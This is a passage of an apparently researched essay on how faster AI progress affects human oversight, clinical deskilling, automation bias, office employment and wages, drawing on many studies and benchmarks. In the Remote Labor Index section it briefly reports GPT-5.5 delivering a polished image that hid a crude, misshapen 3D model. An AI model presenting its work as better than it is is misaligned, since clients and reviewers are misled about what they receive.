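Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report, that some observers see AI's growing role at the leading companies as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models can improve at diagnosis, persuasion or mathematics as well as programming, but people's ability to adapt wouldn't speed up to match. If AI is progressing at twice its former pace, a student who begins a three-year programming degree will graduate after what would once have been six years of progress. AI would likewise advance further during a court case, a safety trial or the passage of a new law.

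The size of this effect depends a good deal on computing power. In the estimate that Kwa borrows, ten times as much research labor with the same number of chips would speed up progress by a factor of only about 3.5. The speedup would be smaller if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and larger if better researchers would need far fewer experiments.

Forecasters therefore disagree. In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the mental work people typically can, not one that surpasses the best of them.

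The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new training method requires running it, which is often expensive.

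The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that self-accelerating progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These forecasts disagree less than they seem to. If Legg's Minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and full automation in 2040, neither forecaster would be wrong. Even Erdil's 20% is a high probability for something that would widen every gap between people and AI within about two years.

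### Counting what review misses

Google's 88% suggests a useful indicator that a company could report every quarter, the share of code changes that need human input. If the share falls, agents may need less help, or people may have stopped looking closely. To tell the difference, the company also has to report how many defects get past its reviewers.

A hypothetical team shows how the two figures work together:

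| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share needing human input | 90% | 50% |
| Changes with a serious defect | 100 | 200 |
| Defects that review catches | 80 | 100 |
| Defects that review misses | 20 | 100 |

The AI in this example has improved a great deal. The share of changes with a serious defect has fallen from 10% to 5%, and reviewers catch more defects than before. But reviewers now miss half of the defects instead of a fifth, and five times as many reach users. A manager who saw only the first two rows would think everything was going well.

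A software team can't tell how many defects it has missed, because counting those that turn up later takes months and leaves out any that nobody finds. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known defects in a random sample of changes, which gives an answer sooner, but the team has to remove them before release. Running the same sample past an AI reviewer working alone would show whether the people add anything. The planted defects should resemble mistakes that AI makes, such as tidy code that solves slightly the wrong problem, because reviewers who are good at spotting typing errors may miss them.

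## Doctors who work with AI

Doctors who use AI are supposed to notice when it is wrong, as programmers are when they review AI-written code. Using AI might gradually weaken their ability to do this, and even a skilled doctor might not improve on the AI's decisions. Medicine has better evidence on both points than the software industry, because clinics record what they find in each patient and can switch an AI system off for a day to see how doctors do without it.

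### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to have a lower risk of bowel cancer.

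*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A comment published with the study, quoted by Scimex, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

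As with the Go players, the comparison can't prove that AI was the cause, because other things changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program. That freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by ten percentage points, the detection rate would drop by about two points even if no one's skill changed.

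Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex. But they couldn't adjust for differences that weren't recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in 37% of cases. Chance may also explain some of the fall. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, and an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones.

The results from the days with AI are also hard to interpret. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which was better than without AI in the same months but below the original 28.4%. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that AI made up for only half of the loss. Or perhaps the later patients were less likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

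A later Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which can be counted without laboratory results. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept almost none of that gain when they stopped.

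The study was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. If so, it would matter more when a clinic that depends on AI has to work without it for a day than when a clinic gives it up altogether.

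Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists may also have improved through practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

### Gains while the AI is on

Patients can still benefit overall if AI finds more when it is on than doctors miss when it is off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a rise from 46.6% to 59.1% among 795 Danish patients. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*,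 which analyzed 17,604 colonoscopies, reports a much smaller gain, with a rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. AI also made no clear difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomized trials. Suppose a clinic gains 8.1 points when AI is on and loses 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. It will find adenomas in more patients overall if it uses AI for more than about 43% of colonoscopies. With a gain of only 2.2 points, as in the 17,604 colonoscopies, it would have to use AI for at least 73%.

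Even this may be too favorable to AI. If endoscopists in the trials had already become worse at working without AI, the trials exaggerated its benefit by comparing it with their weakened performance. In the Polish clinics, the detection rate with AI was below the original rate, so if deskilling caused the whole fall, even using AI in every procedure would not have made up for it.

Breast screening provides stronger evidence of a benefit. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either in the standard way or with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have made radiologists miss more cancers. AI did not read any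 mammograms alone, so the trial doesn't show how much radiologists add to AI.

### Written cases

The best-known trial to include AI working alone, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, it gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the doctors could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references. All of them listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and what they would do next. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer gave the doctors with GPT-4 a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

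GPT-4 alone made better diagnoses than the doctors, but having access to it barely helped them. The comparison favored GPT-4 in some ways. The researchers had refined its instructions in advance, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot at most once before. Clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and summarized the results, so GPT-4 didn't have to work out what to ask.

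GPT-4 helped doctors more in a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about how they would manage patients in written cases, often with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

### Real patients

The largest tests with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most of the patients. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they type, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before going on, but they can reject its advice. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a condition in a child who otherwise "would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed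 the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result, conducted the study. The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool could have improved the notes more than the care by prompting clinicians to write more. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

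A randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

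The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it couldn't have detected a small one, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. If treatment fails for 20 patients in every 1,000, a tool that prevents a quarter of those failures helps only five patients. Experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group, so both studies suggest that the tool improves what clinicians write down. Neither study had AI treat patients alone, which would have been impossible without someone to examine them.

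Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it. They may have been making better decisions, or may just have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. Measuring their work with the tool switched off would help show which.

### When overriding helps

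As in freestyle chess, testing whether a doctor improves on AI requires comparing the AI alone with the doctor and AI together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis covering medicine and many other fields, found that combinations scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI working alone. This puts the combination's typical score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

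The average loss was 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as diagnoses. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19. Few experiments had tested creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

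People are often bad at deciding when to trust the AI if it is better than they are. In one set of experiments, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who knew more about the subject could probably tell better when to trust the AI.

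A simple calculation shows how a doctor can make a good AI worse. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 75%. The doctor accepts the AI's answer in four cases out of five and, in the fifth, chosen at random, uses their own answer instead. The pair is then right in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%

of cases, three points worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the doctor sets aside 200 of the AI's answers, of which 180 were right and 20 wrong. The doctor corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes but turns 45 of the 180 right answers into wrong ones. The other 140 cases come out as they would have anyway.

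The result changes if the doctor has some sense of when the AI is wrong:

| Answers the doctor sets aside | AI mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 200 at random | 15 | 45 | 870 |
| 200, including 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes | 60 | 30 | 930 |

The doctor breaks even if the AI is wrong on 50 of the 200 answers, because the doctor would also get 50 of them wrong. A random selection of 200 answers would include about 20 AI mistakes. Oversight therefore helps only if doctors override the AI on answers that are much more likely than average to be wrong. The calculation may overstate the doctor's accuracy, because cases the AI gets wrong may be harder than average for people too.

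A more accurate AI is harder for a doctor to improve on. If the AI is right in 98% of cases, it makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000. A doctor who still overrides 200 of its answers will lower accuracy to 95%, even if those 200 include every mistake. To be useful, the doctor has to disagree much less often and choose much better which answers to override.

People might learn to do this if they found out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' result and found that only ten included experiments that told participants the correct answers as they went along. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though this estimate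 is very uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain these results.

Doctors often get feedback on their decisions late or not at all. An endoscopist gets a laboratory report on a growth they removed but may never hear about one they missed, and a doctor who sends a patient home may not learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

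### Accepting bad advice

A doctor who overrides the AI at random rejects too much good advice. Automation bias causes the opposite error, accepting bad advice. In the example above, a doctor who always agrees with the AI will be right 90% of the time, which is better than working alone, but will accept all 100 of its mistakes.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that expertise only partly protects doctors from being misled, although a system good enough for clinical use would presumably be wrong much less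 often, and these ratings had no consequences for patients.

AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with AI. The readers may have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

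In another trial in the review, 44 physicians still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's advice contained deliberate errors, even after 20 hours of training on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Evidence of automation bias with real patients is more mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is evidence against copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

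In Kenya, clinicians sometimes followed potentially harmful AI advice and often failed to act on sound advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of its tool. The physicians judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the clinician adopted it fully or in part. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI, although its advice almost always followed local guidelines. The AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 visits, but in 548 others the risk remained.

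Advice can be harder to follow when it comes late. Penda first considered having the AI check a visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, as Korom and colleagues explain, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the checks earlier, to when the clinician finishes each part of the notes. Clinicians could change the decision at either point, but were more likely to do so before they had told the patient the plan.

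### Measuring skill and overrides

Clinics can track deskilling by measuring how well doctors perform without AI after a period of using it. They can collect this data by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish clinics did, which avoids depriving any particular group of patients. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, clinics would have to start using it at different, randomly assigned times, so that researchers could compare doctors who had used it with doctors who hadn't yet.

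Researchers need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. If an endoscopist does only 100 in each period, their rate could move by 12 points by chance alone. The indicator is therefore better suited to judging a group of clinics than an individual doctor.

The *share of overrides that are correct* measures whether doctors improve on the AI's decisions. An override is correct if a biopsy, a specialist or the patient's later health shows that the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, overriding reduces mistakes only if doctors are right in more than half of the overrides where either they or the AI is right. The doctor who overrode at random was right in 15 of 60 such cases (25%), and the doctor with a sense of the AI's mistakes was right in 60 of 90 (67%).

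The randomized trial in Kenya gives a rough idea of how often clinicians are right to override AI advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly sound in 918. Clinicians did not follow the advice at all in 232 cases. Even if those included all 82 alerts with less sound advice, they rejected sound advice in the other 150, so at most 35% of their overrides were correct. Some may have had good reasons that weren't in the notes, such as a patient who refused a test. These clinicians also had less training than physicians, so the figure may not apply to other doctors.

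The 50% threshold changes when some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, overriding an AI's all-clear is worthwhile as long as the doctor is right more than one time in eleven. A high share of correct overrides can also mislead, because a doctor who overrides the AI once a year and is right will score 100%. Clinics should also check a random sample of the cases in which the doctor agreed with the AI, to see how many of the AI's mistakes got through.

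## White-collar jobs and hiring

Penda Health still needed its clinical officers after it introduced AI Consult, because someone had to examine the patients. Much office work, by contrast, ends in a file, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a drawing. If an AI system can produce an equally good one, the buyer may no longer need the person who used to make it. Office workers can therefore lose a job, or never get one, even though their skills have not declined.

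### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, is a set of 1,320 test tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. At the launch in 2025, the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The graders may sometimes have recognized an AI by its style, and any two of them agreed only 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points means little.

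*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

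| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the test | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, music, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They attribute the gap between the tests partly to the kind of output, because AI was much weaker at visual and audio work than at text. The software also held the agents back, since some ran on a Linux desktop that could not run Photoshop. In the first evaluations, the agents also had only an hour per project.

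A whole project also gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client will reject it if any one is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 73% of the time will complete about 4% of such projects. If it improves to 92% per part, it will complete about 43%. Real projects don't divide this neatly, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual parts can produce a sudden jump in the share of projects completed.

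A jump of about that size has since happened. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score like 41.3% by about six points either way.

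Better testing conditions explain some of the rise since 2025. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 had a computing budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. Even so, AI now completes a substantial minority of the projects in the index, which was not the case a year earlier.

Clients would have to look closely to tell which projects were acceptable. For one architectural job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%.

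### Waves and tides

Workers would have little time to prepare if AI went from failing at a type of work to mastering it within months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, MIT FutureTech, April 2026, revised July 2026) found little sign of such "crashing waves". Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 AI models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks, drawn from a US government database of occupations. The main measure was whether a manager would accept the answer without edits.

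On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by similar amounts for short and long tasks. If the trend continues, AI will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this projection a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

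Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, it will succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On METR's software tasks, the same increase in length would lower the success rate to about 34%. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates do not decline with length, so METR's time horizons may be a poor guide to office work in general.

The flat curve also means that giving the AI a shorter task barely improves its chance of success, which makes high reliability hard to reach. No model in this study reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes. The tasks were also easier than real work in some ways, because GPT-4 had selected ones where AI looked likely to save time and each prompt contained all the necessary information.

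AI improved steadily in the MIT study but jumped on the Remote Labor Index. The MIT data end in 2025, before the jump, so AI progress may have sped up since then. The index also counts only complete successes, which can jump even when the underlying abilities improve gradually. If clients buy only finished projects, freelancers may experience that gradual improvement as a sudden change.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

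*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most closely watched evidence on employment. It uses payroll records from the company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over. Software developers and customer service agents, for example, rank high.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

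Companies were hiring fewer beginners, while young people already in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely to leave than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them with tasks. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Other economists have proposed explanations besides AI. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at about 18 percentage points, and remote work did not explain the gap either.

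Overhiring during the pandemic is a better alternative explanation. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. It ended about 17 points below where it started, a larger fall than a simple correction would produce. The pattern also remains when technology companies, which had hired especially heavily, are excluded.

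Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrank to 9 points, or to a statistically uncertain 6 in another version of the sample. Perhaps the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures, so this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

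The ADP sample also overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The decline in hiring of beginners at companies in the ADP sample is well documented, but it is still uncertain how large the decline is nationwide and how much AI contributed to it.

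### Studies that find little or no effect

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay and hours records. It compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but average earnings and hours barely changed. The study ruled out effects larger than about 2%.

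This is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not quickly change most users' pay. But those systems were far weaker than today's. The main results also concern people who already had jobs, whereas in the American data the people affected were mostly those whom employers never hired.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, has tracked the whole American workforce with a monthly household survey. It measures how many workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. In October 2025, the lab reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that part of the change had begun before the release.

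A measure this broad could easily miss what happened to beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in that exposed group would be about 1% of all jobs. The Yale result is strong evidence against mass displacement by that date, and the payroll study doesn't find mass displacement either.

### Fewer office jobs

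Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services has fallen since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). These industries account for over 40% of US GDP and their output is still growing, so a simple slump in demand would not explain the job losses.

The institute, which studies the labor market, offers three explanations: companies are correcting their pandemic overhiring, streamlining their operations, and automating work, including with AI. Because the institute compares these industries only with their own past, it can't show how much each cause contributed.

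Levanon (2026), the institute's chief economist, said in March that AI was starting to eliminate office jobs, but also that the working-age population had stopped growing and immigration policy was having a major impact. With fewer new workers, employment would probably have grown more slowly than in the 2010s even without AI.

Freelance work shows what clients do when they can choose a new worker for every job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rate became more useful, which suggests that clients cared less about expertise and more about price.

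Some freelancers have gained, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects that involve AI. Both companies benefit from this finding, but it is compatible with the earlier one because AI can make ordinary expertise cheaper while creating well-paid work for people who know how to use it.

### Why use lags behind ability

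An AI system that can do a task may still be more trouble than it is worth. Suppose a person takes *h* hours to do a task and *r* hours to review an AI's attempt, and has to start from scratch if the attempt is no good. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is

*r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

This is less than *h* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*h*. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to review, AI needs to succeed only about one time in seven to save time on average. If the review takes four hours, it has to succeed more than four times in seven.

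By this calculation, AI should already be in use almost everywhere that review is quick, but it holds only if the reviewer catches every bad result. Reliability matters more than the average time saved. If a wrong figure in a contract could cost a company a million dollars, missing one would wipe out the savings from thousands of good contracts.

Legal liability can also keep people employed to check an AI system's work, even if their checks add little. An accountant who signs false accounts can lose their license, and a client can sue the firm. If an AI system prepares the accounts, the firm will probably still want a person to sign them, and a careful person will check them before signing.

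Most jobs also involve more than producing files. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that computer use is only one part of most jobs. GDPval leaves out work that involves talking to other people or relies on unwritten knowledge, and the models it tested did worse when they got less background information. An employer has to collect that information, connect the AI to its systems and decide who does what. Patwardhan and colleagues note that companies took decades to reorganize around electricity.

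Even a capable AI can be too expensive. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project in the Remote Labor Index, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because most attempts failed. The professionals charged $633 on average. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $360. These are rough upper estimates, because many attempts cost less than the limit, but they exclude the time clients spend checking the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the top model is already not worth its price for many tasks.

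Of these obstacles, cost seems to be falling fastest. Reorganization takes longer, but companies have to do most of it only once. Today's small effects on total employment are a poor measure of what today's AI could eventually do, let alone what its successors could do.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't guarantee

Economists have an old reason to doubt that machines will leave people with nothing to do. In 1817, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, and the same argument applies to people and AI.

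Suppose an AI system can write 100 contracts or translate 10 letters with an hour of computing, and a person can write one contract or translate two letters in an hour:

| | Contracts per hour | Letters per hour | Contracts given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose an AI is better than people at both writing contracts and translating letters, but gives up ten contracts for every letter it translates, while a person gives up only half a contract. If there isn't enough computing for all the contracts and letters people want, the AI should write contracts and people should translate. People have a comparative advantage in translation because they give up fewer contracts to do it.

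This shows that there can be useful work for people, but not that it pays enough to live on. In an hour, a person translates two letters, which would take the AI a fifth of an hour of computing. If computing costs $20 an hour, the person's work saves the buyer $4. A buyer who only wants the letters won't pay more than that. In general,

highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace an hour of work

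The highest wage falls to $2 if engineers halve the computing needed for a letter, and rises to $100 if scarcity pushes the price of computing to $500 an hour. In both cases, comparative advantage implies only that the person can find work by accepting a low enough wage.

Horses are the usual cautionary example for workers. They could still pull carts after tractors and trucks arrived, but for most work their labor was no longer worth the cost of feeding and housing them. The number of horses and mules in the US fell from more than 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

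A wage cap of a few dollars an hour is plausible at current computing prices. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model used $26.54 of computing per task on a set of nine tests. If one such task replaced seven hours of professional work, the average for GDPval, computing would cost about $3.80 per hour of human work. Nobody has shown that the test tasks replace that much work, and the buyer would also have to pay for checking and failed attempts. For now, those extra costs keep the cap on most professional wages much higher.

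The economist Pascual Restrepo works out the long-run version of this argument in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work and that computing keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without and which might include live theater. In this scenario, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Their wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace them, and labor's share of national income approaches zero.

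Workers' share of national income can fall even if their wages don't. If workers earn $60 out of a national income of $100, and income grows to $1,000 while their pay stays the same, their share drops from 60% to 6%. They can buy as much as before, but the new income goes to the owners of computing and other capital, which could weaken workers' political bargaining power.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages depend on the speed of automation relative to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. More capital makes each worker more productive, while automation leaves workers competing for fewer tasks. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough complex tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse, and they may start falling before that if automation outpaces investment.

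### The optimists' reply

In 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Chips and electricity are limited, and some uses for them, such as designing medicines, may be enormously valuable. If those uses drive up the price of computing, it would be wasteful to use computing for work that people can do, and the cap on people's wages would be high.

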